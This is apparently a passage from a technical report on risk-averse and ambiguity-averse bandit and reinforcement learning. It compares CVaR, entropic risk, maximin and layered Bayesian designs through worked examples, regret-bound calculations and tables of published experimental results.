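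Changing only how the agent is credited can make a problem unlearnable. *Decision Variance in Online Learning* (2018) keeps one fixed law per arm but sums the mean-variance of each round's reward, including the variance from not knowing in advance which arm the agent will pick. Worst-case regret then grows in proportion to N, even if the agent sees the rewards of all the arms. For example, suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and another has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, so both have a mean-variance of 0.5. If the data lead the agent to each arm in half of its runs, its reward in that round has a mean of 0.75 and a variance of 0.3125, so its mean-variance is only 0.4375. Risk regret as defined earlier would be zero, because it credits the agent with the value of whichever arm it plays.

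It also helps to put numbers into a bound before asking whether it carries over. Tan and colleagues give a bound for every risk measure whose values for two distributions differ by at most a constant L times the area between their distribution functions. For CVaR at 0.5, L is 2. With arms S and R and a million rounds, their bound is about 6.7 million, which is more than the largest possible risk regret of 300,000.

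### Case 1: one pair of arms, two objectives

This case and the next two are constructed for illustration. Arm S always pays 0.5, and arm R pays 1 with a fixed probability of 0.6. The true hypothesis is precise, so maximin regret compares the agent with R's mean of 0.6, and each pull of S costs 0.1. Under CVaR at level 0.5, S is worth 0.5 and R is worth 0.2, so each pull of R costs 0.3 in risk regret. The agent pulls one of the two arms in every round, which gives

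risk regret / 0.3 + maximin regret / 0.1 = N.

No algorithm can keep both terms sublinear, because their sum is N. Playing R in a quarter of rounds minimizes the larger of the two regrets, making both 75,000 over a million rounds. CVaR-UCB has a risk regret of at most about 760, so its maximin regret is at least 99,700. Ordinary UCB has an expected regret of at most about 1,100, so its risk regret is at least 296,700.

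A bound on expected regret doesn't carry over to risk regret here because expected regret uses too high a value for playing R, 0.6 instead of 0.2. A bound on risk regret doesn't carry over to expected regret either, because its benchmark is too low, 0.5 instead of 0.6.

The two objectives disagree only when R's success probability p is between 0.5 and 0.75. R has the higher mean once p exceeds 0.5, but its CVaR, which is 2p − 1 when p is at least 0.5, is higher than S's only once p exceeds 0.75. At p = 0.9, each pull of S adds 0.4 to expected regret and 0.3 to risk regret, so multiplying any bound on expected regret by 0.75 gives a bound on risk regret. With more arms, the same conversion works if one arm is the unique best under both criteria. The multiplier is then the largest ratio, among the other arms, of an arm's CVaR gap to its mean gap.

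Some published guarantees rely on this agreement. Cassel and colleagues describe MaRaB, a 2013 algorithm that uses CVaR to choose arms. The MaRaB paper analyses only the algorithm's average reward, in the limiting case α = 0, and assumes that the arm with the best CVaR also has the best mean. Its theorem is therefore no use to a designer who wants CVaR because it may pick a different arm from the mean.

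### Case 2: an arm that changes after exploration

An explore-then-commit learner plays each of two arms N^(2/3) times, estimates their values, and plays the arm with the higher estimate for the rest of the run. This works if each arm's reward distribution is fixed. Exploration takes 2N^(2/3) of the N rounds, and the error in the estimated means is of order √(ln N)/N^(1/3). For CVaR, the error is at most about 1/α times as large. The total regret is therefore of order N^(2/3) for both the mean and CVaR, up to a logarithmic factor.

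With S and R as in Case 1, the CVaR version of this learner almost certainly commits to S. Its risk regret is about 139 over ten thousand rounds (0.014 per round) and 3,000 over a million (0.003 per round).

Now suppose the true hypothesis allows R's reward in each round to follow any distribution with a mean in [0.4, 0.8]. R could then yield exactly 0.8 in every exploration round and exactly 0.4 afterwards. The learner would commit to R, although S would have guaranteed 0.5 per round.

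| Rounds | Trials per arm | Earned while exploring | Earned afterwards | Total | Guaranteed by S | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 464 | 603 | 3,629 | 4,232 | 5,000 | 768 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 13,000 | 392,000 | 405,000 | 500,000 | 95,000 |

The shortfall per round rises from 0.077 to 0.095 and approaches 0.1, so the maximin regret is linear.

The fixed-law theorem doesn't carry over because it doesn't cover this environment. The risk measure doesn't cause the failure, since each reward is certain once nature has picked the law. CVaR and entropic risk both value a certain payment at its own amount, so they value R at 0.8 during exploration and 0.4 afterwards for any α or β. Making the agent more risk-averse therefore wouldn't change its choice.

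An algorithm can do well outside the environments its theorem covers. Suppose R pays 0.8 on its first 464 plays and 0.4 on every later one. UCB runs for ten thousand rounds with a bonus of √(ln N / t), the right size for rewards between 0 and 1. It keeps updating R's average, and as the average falls it moves most of its plays to S. It earns about 4,936, which is 64 less than S guarantees. If the drop comes after 10,000 plays of R in a run of a million rounds, the shortfall is about 620. The explore-then-commit learner loses far more because it stops using new data.

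Laws that change only occasionally are an intermediate case between fixed laws and a free choice every round. *A Risk-Averse Framework for Non-Stationary Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) defines risk regret for arms whose laws stay fixed between switches. R switches once in Case 2, so a guarantee of this kind could cover it, but the hypothesis also permits a switch in every round. The framework requires a risk measure that changes only slightly when the laws change slightly. CVaR meets this requirement, but less well at small α, because it magnifies changes in a law, like estimation errors, by up to 1/α.

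If the laws are almost fixed, another option is to accept a linear term in the bound. Appel and Kosoy describe such results, where the coefficient depends on how far the environment is from the agent's hypothesis class. A coefficient of 0.01 allows 10,000 extra regret over a million rounds. Appel and Kosoy object that these results typically need a hypothesis that is accurate in every state, while realistic approximations often fail in some states.

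### Case 3: a risk measure written as a hypothesis

CVaR at 0.5 values R at its lowest mean over success probabilities in [0.2, 1]. A designer who wants a risk-averse agent might therefore give it this set as an imprecise hypothesis and rely on an infra-Bayesian regret bound. This seems to work at first, because under the hypothesis R guarantees a mean of 0.2 and S guarantees 0.5, so the benchmark of 0.5 equals the best CVaR.

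Suppose that R's success probability is fixed at 0.6, and that the class also contains the precise hypothesis that it is 0.6. Both hypotheses are then true. Low regret against the precise one requires an average reward of about 0.6, which the agent can earn only by playing R almost all the time. If its maximin regret over a million rounds is at most 1,100, it plays S at most 11,000 times. It has then learned not to use the caution the designer intended, and its risk regret is at least 296,700, as with ordinary UCB.

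Leaving out the precise hypothesis doesn't solve the problem. An agent that plays R when the success probability is 0.6 earns more than the benchmark of 0.5, so the regret bound allows playing S but doesn't require it. IUCB would play S if [0.2, 1] were its only hypothesis about R, but this doesn't follow from its regret bound. It follows from IUCB's rule of always picking the arm with the best guarantee under its current hypothesis.

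A realistic agent also has to learn the reference probability, so the designer would include one CVaR set for each candidate value. For a reference probability of 0.8, the set is [0.6, 1], which contains the true probability of 0.6. That hypothesis is therefore true, and it guarantees 0.6 from R. Low regret against every hypothesis in the class again forces the agent to play R, even though the designer did not include the precise hypothesis that R succeeds 60% of the time.

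The same thing happens at every level α and for every true law Q. The reference law can be a mixture that follows Q with probability α and otherwise gives the highest possible reward. The worst fraction α of outcomes under this mixture is distributed as Q, so the mixture's CVaR set contains Q, and the lowest mean in that set is Q's mean. If the class includes all such sets, a learner with low regret against each of them ends up maximizing expected reward.

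### Precise hypotheses

If every hypothesis assigns each arm a single probability distribution, nature has no choice to make, so an arm's guaranteed mean is its mean. Maximin regret then equals expected regret, and a bound on one is also a bound on the other.

A general theorem may give a weaker bound than a specialized one. Kosoy shows that ordinary linear bandits, in which an arm's mean reward is a linear function of its D features, are a special case of the imprecise bandits that IUCB handles. For these, IUCB's regret bound is of order D²√N, up to logarithmic factors, while a specialized algorithm achieves D√N. With twenty features, the general bound is about twenty times larger, ignoring constants. The later method of Appel and Kosoy removes this extra factor.

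For expected regret, the distributions can change between rounds as long as their means stay fixed. Kosoy notes that the proofs then need a version of Hoeffding's inequality for dependent draws, which makes the constants only somewhat worse. Fixed means are not enough for CVaR. If R is exactly 0.6 in some rounds, and in others is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, its mean stays at 0.6 but its CVaR at level 0.5 changes between 0.6 and 0.2.

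### Finitely many arms

Adversarial bandit bounds imply maximin bounds when the number of arms K is finite. Adversarial theorems cover every environment that an imprecise hypothesis can permit, and they measure the agent's expected reward in the same way. The arm with the highest guaranteed mean earns at least that mean in every round, whatever nature does. The best arm in hindsight earns at least as much as this arm, so the adversarial benchmark is at least as high as the maximin one. An adversarial regret bound of order √(KN) is therefore also a bound on maximin regret, even for hypotheses that only set bounds on a mean, such as [0.4, 0.8] for R.

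UCB also has a maximin bound, which explains why it did well in Case 2. Let f be the highest guaranteed mean. The arm that guarantees f very probably keeps an average reward plus bonus of at least f, because its mean never falls below f. UCB plays another arm only if that arm's average plus bonus is at least as high. An arm that it plays t times therefore falls short of f by at most about √(ln N / t) per play, or √(t ln N) in total. Over K arms and N rounds, these shortfalls add up to at most about √(KN ln N), which is roughly 5,300 for two arms and a million rounds.

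The argument for UCB requires a benchmark that a single arm can guarantee. Suppose that in every round nature chooses which of two arms gives a reward of 1 and which gives 0. Neither arm alone guarantees more than 0, but a coin toss between them guarantees an expected reward of 0.5 if nature must choose before the toss. Adversarial algorithms randomize and can approach 0.5 per round. UCB is deterministic, so nature can predict every play and set its reward to 0. The second question in the checklist therefore also covers what nature may react to.

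Having finitely many arms matters too. Kosoy studies a problem in which the arms are the points on the surface of a ball in D dimensions. In the limiting case, each hypothesis restricts the mean outcome to one side of a plane. Every algorithm then has regret at least of order N^((D−3)/(D−1)), which is N^0.9 for D = 21. No exponent below 1 works for all D, so hypotheses that only set bounds can make a large problem practically unlearnable, even though they are harmless with two arms.

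Using an adversarial bound can also mean giving up a faster rate. No adversarial bound grows only logarithmically with N, but IUCB's bound does when there is a positive gap g between hypotheses. For a zero-sum game in which the agent has K₁ strategies and its opponent has K₂, Kosoy's bound is of order (K₁K₂)^(17/3) ln N / g. With two strategies each and a gap of 0.1, it drops below the adversarial bound of √(K₁N) only after about 200 billion rounds, if both hidden constants are 1. For a small game, the adversarial bound is therefore more informative in practice.

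A regret guarantee proved for the mean in an adversarial setting does not carry over to every risk measure. *Risk-Sensitive Online Algorithms* (2024) cites earlier work on learning with expert advice, a related problem in which the agent normally sees the reward every option would have given. That work ruled out sublinear regret for mean-variance and for the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean reward divided by the standard deviation of the rewards.

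### Putting risk aversion into the reward

If a utility function u describes the agent's risk aversion, the designer can replace each reward x with u(x) before passing it to the algorithm. Every bound on expected or maximin regret then applies to utility, as long as the utilities stay within the range the theorem requires. The designer may still want to convert the bound back into units of reward, which can make it much looser for entropic risk.

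For rewards between 0 and G, the utility function behind entropic risk, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is

u(x) = (1 − e^(−βx)) / (1 − e^(−βG)).

If the expected regret in utility is at most B, the entropic risk regret is at most

B × (e^(βG) − 1)/β.

The factor comes from the logarithm in the entropic formula, which is steepest when the average of e^(−βX) takes its smallest possible value, e^(−βG). For β = 1, the factor is about 1.7 if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and about 22,000 if they lie between 0 and 10. In the second case, with two arms and UCB's general √N bound, the converted bound takes more than three billion rounds to fall below 10 per round, which is already the maximum possible regret.

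A better algorithm can avoid only part of this loss. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a bandit example to prove that, for episodes of H steps, regret over T steps is at least (e^(|β|H/2) − 1)/|β| times √(T ln T), up to a constant factor. With β = 1 and H = 10, the multiplier of √(T ln T) is about 147, ignoring that constant.

Anyone applying such a result to a cautious agent needs to check the sign of β. *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a similar lower bound for bandits with finitely many arms, but for positive β, which means risk-seeking in its convention. *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds* (2022) also proves its lower bound for positive β and leaves open whether a similar one holds for negative β, the risk-averse case in its notation.

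For simple bandits, a rough calculation suggests the factor is the same for a risk-averse agent (β > 0 in the notation used here). If an arm pays 0 with probability p ≈ e^(−βG) and G otherwise, then after N plays the agent can't detect a change in p smaller than about √(p/N). A change of that size shifts the arm's entropic value by an amount of order 1/(β√(pN)), which adds up to e^(βG/2)√N/β over N rounds. The rest of the gap between 147 and 22,000 comes from the conversion, which assumes the logarithm's steepest slope and ignores how little the utilities vary there.

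No fixed utility function reproduces CVaR. By its formula, an arm's CVaR is the highest expected value, over all thresholds ξ, of the utility

u_ξ(x) = ξ − (1/α)(ξ − x)⁺.

The best threshold depends on the arm, so using the same threshold for both arms in Case 1 can reverse the choice. With ξ = 0.5, S is worth 0.5 and R 0.1, but with ξ = 1, S is worth 0 and R 0.2.

The designer can avoid this problem by letting the agent choose an arm and a threshold together. The best pair has a value equal to the CVaR of the best arm, and no pair has a value above the CVaR of its own arm. Risk regret is therefore at most the expected regret for the pairs, so any bound on that expected regret also bounds risk regret.

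In Case 1, the thresholds 0.5 and 1 give four pairs with utilities between −1 and 1. UCB's logarithmic bound for four arms with a gap of 0.3 is about 2,960 over a million rounds. This is higher than the bound of about 760 for CVaR-UCB, partly because UCB treats the pairs as unrelated, even though the utility under both thresholds can be calculated from a single reward from R. If the designer doesn't know the possible rewards in advance, the agent needs a grid of thresholds, which adds pairs and a small rounding error in each round.

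## Building an agent that is cautious about both

An agent with one kind of caution can accept an arm that an agent with both would reject. Suppose arm S pays a sure 0.5, and arm R pays 1 with a probability that can be anywhere in [0.7, 0.9] in each round, and 0 otherwise. A maxmin agent plays R because its lowest mean is 0.7. A CVaR agent at level 0.5 with a reference probability of 0.8 also plays R, which it values at 0.6. But R's CVaR falls to 0.4 when the probability is 0.7, so an agent that ranks arms by their worst-case CVaR plays S.

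Designers have combined the two kinds of caution by pooling all the uncertainty into one probability distribution and applying a risk measure to it, by applying one risk measure within each hypothesis and another across hypotheses, or by taking the lowest value of a risk measure over a credal set. The last two methods can each fail in a way that is easy to miss.

### Pooling everything into one law

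*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) takes the pooled approach. The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities between states. It starts with a prior over them, updates it by Bayes' rule, and maximizes the CVaR of its total reward, which depends on both the unknown probabilities and chance.

They prove that this CVaR equals the lowest expected total that an adversary can bring about by reweighting the prior and the transition probabilities. For every model and every sequence of events, the adversary has to satisfy

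(factor on the model) × (product of the factors on each transition) ≤ 1/α.

The adversary therefore has one budget for both kinds of uncertainty. Take arm U from the smooth-model example, whose fixed success rate is 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability, and let α be 0.5. For a single pull, the adversary can raise the weight on 0.3 from 0.5 to 0.7, a factor of 1.4, and the failure probability when the rate is 0.3 from 0.7 to 1, a factor of about 1.43. The product is 2, which uses the whole budget, and U is worth 0.

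To plan ahead, the agent tracks the remaining budget with a number y that starts at α. If the adversary multiplies an event's probability by ξ and the event happens, y becomes yξ. For example, if y is 0.5 and a bad event happens whose probability the adversary had doubled, y rises to 1. At that point the budget is gone, and the agent maximizes ordinary expected reward from then on.

In one experiment, a betting game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 at even odds in each of six stages. Its prior over the chance of winning is a beta distribution with parameters 10/11 and 1/11, so it expects to win about 91% of bets. A comparison method replaced this prior with its average. At α = 0.03, that method ended with nothing in the worst 3% of cases, while Rigter and colleagues' algorithm kept 9.98 by hardly betting.

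The prior explains the difference. If the chance of winning were known to be 10/11, the agent would lose its first two bets with probability 0.8%. Under the beta prior the probability is 5%, because a first loss makes it more likely that the odds are bad. The probability of losing all six bets is 1.9% under the prior, but less than one in a million if the chance of winning is fixed at 10/11. An agent that replaces the prior with its average can therefore badly underestimate the risk of a very low total reward, even if it applies CVaR correctly.

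In a second experiment, a car had to navigate roads with unknown travel times. With α = 0.2, the algorithm achieved a CVaR of 27.8 and a mean of 38.3, while an agent that maximized expected reward achieved a CVaR of 21.5 and a mean of 50.2. Rigter and colleagues drew the true model from the agent's prior in every test episode, so they didn't test what happens when the prior is wrong. The method also has to compute a posterior at every node of its search tree, which rules out complicated priors.

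Like any law-invariant rule, a pooled agent can't show the Ellsberg pattern. For a single pull at α = 0.5, U and an arm with a known success rate of 0.5 are both worth 0. Over a total of a hundred pulls, the agent prefers the known arm, which is worth about 0.46 per pull against 0.30 for U, because U's hundred rewards share one unknown rate and so good and bad luck don't cancel out. If the agent knew that a fair coin had chosen between the two rates, it would value U at the same 0.30.

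This design seems right for someone who trusts the prior and cares about the total. Because the history is part of the state, the agent can also plan to gather information, which many cautious agents fail to do.

### One measure inside each hypothesis, another across them

A layered agent first applies a risk measure to an arm's law under each hypothesis. It then applies a second measure to the resulting values, using its posterior over the hypotheses:

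V(a) = outer measure, over hypotheses h, of [ inner measure of a's law under h ].

*A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ma, Chen and Xu, 2024) develops this for problems with many steps. It applies both measures at every step and lets the policy depend on the current posterior, so the agent can plan backwards from the end. The outer measure can be a plain average, but that choice is not neutral.

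Suppose the inner measure is CVaR at level 0.5. Arm U is then worth 0 if its rate is 0.3 and 0.4 if its rate is 0.7, so it averages 0.2. An arm with a known rate of 0.5 is worth 0. The agent was not designed to seek ambiguity, but it does so here by preferring arm U, even though both arms are equally likely to give a reward on the next pull.

This happens because the average of the laws' CVaRs is never below the CVaR of their mixture, and is often above it. CVaR is the highest average score over all choices of threshold. When the agent evaluates each law separately, it can use the best threshold for each one, but it must use a single threshold for a mixture. Entropic risk has the same property. With entropic risk at β = 1 within each law and a plain average across laws, U has a value of 0.397 and the known arm 0.380.

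In *SENTINEL*, Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2021) prove a related result, that averaging the risk over models gives a lower estimate than applying a second risk measure across them. They also simulated mixtures of 100 normal distributions and compared both kinds of estimate with the CVaR of the pooled data. Averaging the individual CVaRs always understated the risk, most clearly at levels of 0.5 and below, while applying CVaR a second time came closer. However, the pooled design computes this benchmark directly. The simulation is good evidence against plain averaging, but it doesn't establish how much extra caution an agent should take when it doesn't know the true distribution.

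Their algorithm trains several neural networks, each on a random third of the data. Each network predicts a full distribution of returns, and disagreement between the networks is used to measure uncertainty about the model. The algorithm computes the CVaR of each network's distribution, then takes the CVaR of those values across the networks. They tested four networks on a simulated five-lane highway with ten other cars.

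| Version of the four-network agent | Average return | Average number of crashes |
|---|---|---|
| No risk measure | 26.6 | 617 |
| CVaR inside, average outside | 26.8 | 646 |
| CVaR inside and outside | 27.4 | 341 |

The averages are over 20 runs. The difference between the first two rows is well within experimental error, so applying CVaR to outcomes and then averaging across the networks did not measurably reduce crashes. Applying CVaR across the networks as well nearly halved them. With only four equally weighted networks, CVaR at level 0.25 across them is the lowest of four values, which is a crude way to represent what the agent doesn't know.

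An outer CVaR doesn't always cure ambiguity seeking. At an outer level of 0.8, U is worth 0.15, still more than the known arm's 0. At 0.5 or below the two arms tie, because the known arm already has the lowest possible value. Entropic risk gives the designer more control here. If the outer β equals the inner one, the agent is exactly neutral to ambiguity, and if it is larger, the agent is averse. With 1 inside and 3 outside, U is worth 0.347 against the known arm's 0.380. (This is the smooth ambiguity model with an exponential utility function.)

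The levels of two CVaRs also multiply. The adversary has separate budgets for hypotheses and outcomes, so with both levels at 0.25 it can make an event up to 16 times as likely. A designer who meant to guard against the worst quarter of cases may get an agent nearly as cautious as a pooled one that considers only the worst 6%.

### What the layered design learns

Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*, allow any loss that is convex in how often the agent takes each action in each state. They combine the losses under different models using any coherent risk measure, such as CVaR. Planning backwards generally can't solve this objective, so they improve the policy by gradient steps. For CVaR, their algorithm draws models from the posterior, finds the ones under which the current policy does worst, and adjusts the policy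 using only those.

The experiments used Frozen Lake, a small grid-world task, with five data points and then with fifty. The inner loss in the table is the ordinary expected cost, so only the caution about hypotheses varies. The paper's risk level of 0.9 is α = 0.1 in this report's convention.

| Method | Cost with 5 data points | Cost with 50 data points |
|---|---|---|
| Single best-fitting model | 37.06 | 33.34 |
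| Worst case near that model, best setting | 35.22 | 32.86 |
| Average over the posterior | 33.89 | 32.78 |
| CVaR over the posterior, α = 0.5 | 33.10 | 32.76 |
| CVaR over the posterior, α = 0.1 | 32.85 | 32.74 |
| Best policy for the true model | 32.50 | 32.50 |

With five data points, most of the improvement comes from averaging over the posterior instead of using one fitted model, and CVaR adds a smaller gain. More caution lowered both the average cost and its spread, although the effect on the average could reverse on a different task. The comparison with the worst-case method is weaker because that method was adapted from an algorithm designed for another setting.

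*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a similar combination, taking the expectation over outcomes first and then CVaR over the posterior on transition probabilities. Such an agent is averse to ambiguity but neutral to outcome risk. At α = 0.5, it values U at 0.3 and the known arm at 0.5. For a fixed policy, the paper finds that the difference between the risk-averse value and the true value shrinks as one over the square root of the number of observations.

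An agent with a layered design becomes less cautious about hypotheses as the data accumulate. Wang and colleagues prove that the performance of their best policy converges to that of the best policy for the true model, and Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for theirs. The inner measure remains, so the agent ends up cautious only about outcomes, which is the right behaviour if the law is fixed.

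These theorems require suitable data. Wang and colleagues assume, roughly, that every possible observation has a positive chance of appearing. A layered agent that always plays the arm with the highest current value may not collect such data. Suppose arm W has a rate of 0.6 or 0.9, equally likely, so its inner CVaR at level 0.5 is 0.2 or 0.8. An outer CVaR at level 0.5 then values W at 0.2, so the agent never tries it if another arm pays a sure 0.4. Eriksson and colleagues' algorithm also picks the action with the highest value and adds no exploration bonus.

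### The worst risk measure over a credal set

If the law can keep changing, a posterior over fixed laws describes the wrong situation. The agent can instead use

V(a) = min over P in C(a) of CVaR_α(P),

where C(a) is the set of laws that nature may use for arm a. The table compares the designs on two pairs of arms, with every CVaR at level 0.5. For the last row, the credal set includes both rates and everything between them.

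| Rule | Known 0.5 | 0.3 or 0.7 | Known 0.75 | 0.6 or 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR of the pooled law | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CVaR inside, average outside | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CVaR inside and outside | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Mean inside, CVaR outside | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Worst CVaR over the set | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The second pair makes a better Ellsberg test because no value is already at the minimum when the test begins. On that pair, the agent with two layers of CVaR and the worst-case agent give the same answers at first. Their answers differ after 18 successes in 20 pulls of W. The posterior weight on 0.9 rises to about 99%, so the layered agent values W at 0.79. If nature can choose a new rate between 0.6 and 0.9 in each round, the worst-case agent should keep valuing W at 0.2.

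In this design, it is easy to overlook that adding mixtures of laws to the set can lower an arm's worst-case CVaR. Suppose an arm's payoff follows one of two laws. The first always pays 0.4, and the second pays 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. Both have a CVaR of 0.4 at level 0.5, so a program that takes the minimum over a list of the two laws gives the arm a value of 0.4. A mixture with weight 5/7 on the second law pays 0 with probability 3/14, 0.4 with probability 4/14, and 1 otherwise. Its worst half consists of the zeros and the 0.4s, so its CVaR is 0.4 × (4/14) / 0.5, or about 0.229.

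Adding the mixtures to the list changes nothing under maxmin, but it can change the agent's choice under CVaR. An agent that uses the list prefers this arm to a sure 0.3, while one that uses the convex set prefers the sure 0.3. The convex set seems safer because the law could change between rounds. If rewards follow the second law in five rounds out of seven and the first in the other two, the agent's long-run record of rewards looks like the mixture, with a CVaR of 0.229. The record would have a CVaR of 0.4 only if the rewards followed the same law in every round.

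Entropic risk does not have this problem because it is an increasing function of the expected value of −exp(−βX). Its value for a mixture of two laws therefore lies between its values for those laws, so the minimum over the list is also the minimum over the convex set.

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty instead of a set, for games between several learning agents. Each agent applies one risk measure to the random next state and another to the other players' actions. The paper separates the two measures because the environment's randomness stays the same while the other players' strategies change. In its worst-case form, the second measure replaces the expected strategies with less favourable ones, with a penalty that depends on the size of the change.

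Their regret bound over K episodes has a term that grows like √K and a term proportional to K times the approximation errors in the risk measures and the equilibrium calculation, so it is useful only if those errors are small. On coordination tasks, their agents did about as well as agents based on Nash equilibrium when playing with copies of themselves, and considerably better with unfamiliar partners. But the entropic version of the second measure depends only on the distribution of the other players' actions, so it also penalizes a partner that openly tosses a fair coin. So separate measures for separate sources of randomness are not enough to make an agent react to ambiguity as such.

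### A guarantee for the worst-case CVaR

Pairing each arm with a threshold turned CVaR into an ordinary expected reward when the laws were fixed. This also works for credal sets. The derivation below combines known results but doesn't come from a published theorem, so anyone who relies on it should check the steps. Rewards and thresholds lie between 0 and 1.

1. Before each round, the agent chooses an arm and a threshold c. After receiving the reward r, it computes the score s_c(r) = c − max(c − r, 0)/α.
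2. As with fixed laws, CVaR_α(P) is the highest value of E_P[s_c(r)] over all thresholds, by a formula that Tan and colleagues credit to Rockafellar and Uryasev.
3. The arm's value is therefore the minimum over laws of the maximum over thresholds. The expected score is linear in the law and concave in c. If the credal set is closed and convex and there are finitely many possible rewards, a standard minimax theorem allows the two operations to change places:

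min over P of max over c of E_P[s_c(r)] = max over c of min over P of E_P[s_c(r)].

4. The right-hand side is the guaranteed expected score of the best threshold for that arm. An agent that treats each pair of arm and threshold as one action faces an ordinary maximin problem, with the score as its reward.
5. Scores lie between −(1 − α)/α and 1. The scaled score 1 − α + α s_c(r) lies between 0 and 1, as Appel and Kosoy require. If a learner's maximin regret in scaled scores is at most B, its regret in CVaR units is at most B/α.

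We can check step 3 on the arm with two possible laws. At α = 0.5, the law that always pays 0.4 has a score of c when c is at most 0.4, and 0.8 − c when c is larger. The other law has an expected score of 0.4c.

| Threshold c | Sure 0.4 | 1 with probability 0.7 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.571 | 0.229 | 0.229 | 0.229 |
| 0.7 | 0.100 | 0.280 | 0.100 |
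| 1 | −0.200 | 0.400 | −0.200 |

The best guaranteed score is 0.229, at c = 4/7, and it equals the CVaR of the worst mixture. If the agent could choose c after learning the law, it would get 0.4 under either law. Since it has to choose first, the construction guarantees only the value for the convex set.

Let V* be the best worst-case CVaR of any arm under the true hypothesis. The expected score in a round is never above the CVaR of the law that nature used for the arm played, so over N rounds,

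expected sum of those CVaRs ≥ N × V* − B/α.

This fixes the problem with writing CVaR into the hypotheses, where the agent had to ignore its caution to get low regret against a precise hypothesis. Suppose R's success rate is fixed at 0.6 and the class contains that hypothesis. R's best expected score is 0.2 and S's is 0.5, so the agent must now play S to get low regret. In the example where R's rate can be anywhere in [0.7, 0.9], R's guaranteed score is 0.4 and S's is 0.5, so S again sets the benchmark.

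The factor 1/α can make the bound useless. With two arms and eleven evenly spaced thresholds, the agent has 22 actions, and UCB's maximin bound of about √(22 N ln N) is 17,400 in scaled scores over a million rounds. In CVaR units, this is 0.035 per round at α = 0.5 but 0.35 at α = 0.05, which is larger than most differences between arms. The agent can lose up to another 0.1 per round because the best threshold may lie between two grid points. A learner that used each reward to update the scores for all eleven thresholds should do better. For infra-Bayesian algorithms such as E2D, the designer would have to recompute the decision-estimation coefficient with the new scores.

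The guarantee applies to the CVaR of each round's reward, not to the CVaR of the total. An agent judged on its total over a hundred rounds should prefer R at a known rate of 0.6 to S, but the construction would lead it to choose S. To address this, a designer can treat each block of a hundred rounds as one episode, with a whole policy as the action and the block's average reward per round as the reward. The bound then covers the CVaR of each block's total, but the number of policies is enormous, and N counts blocks instead of rounds.
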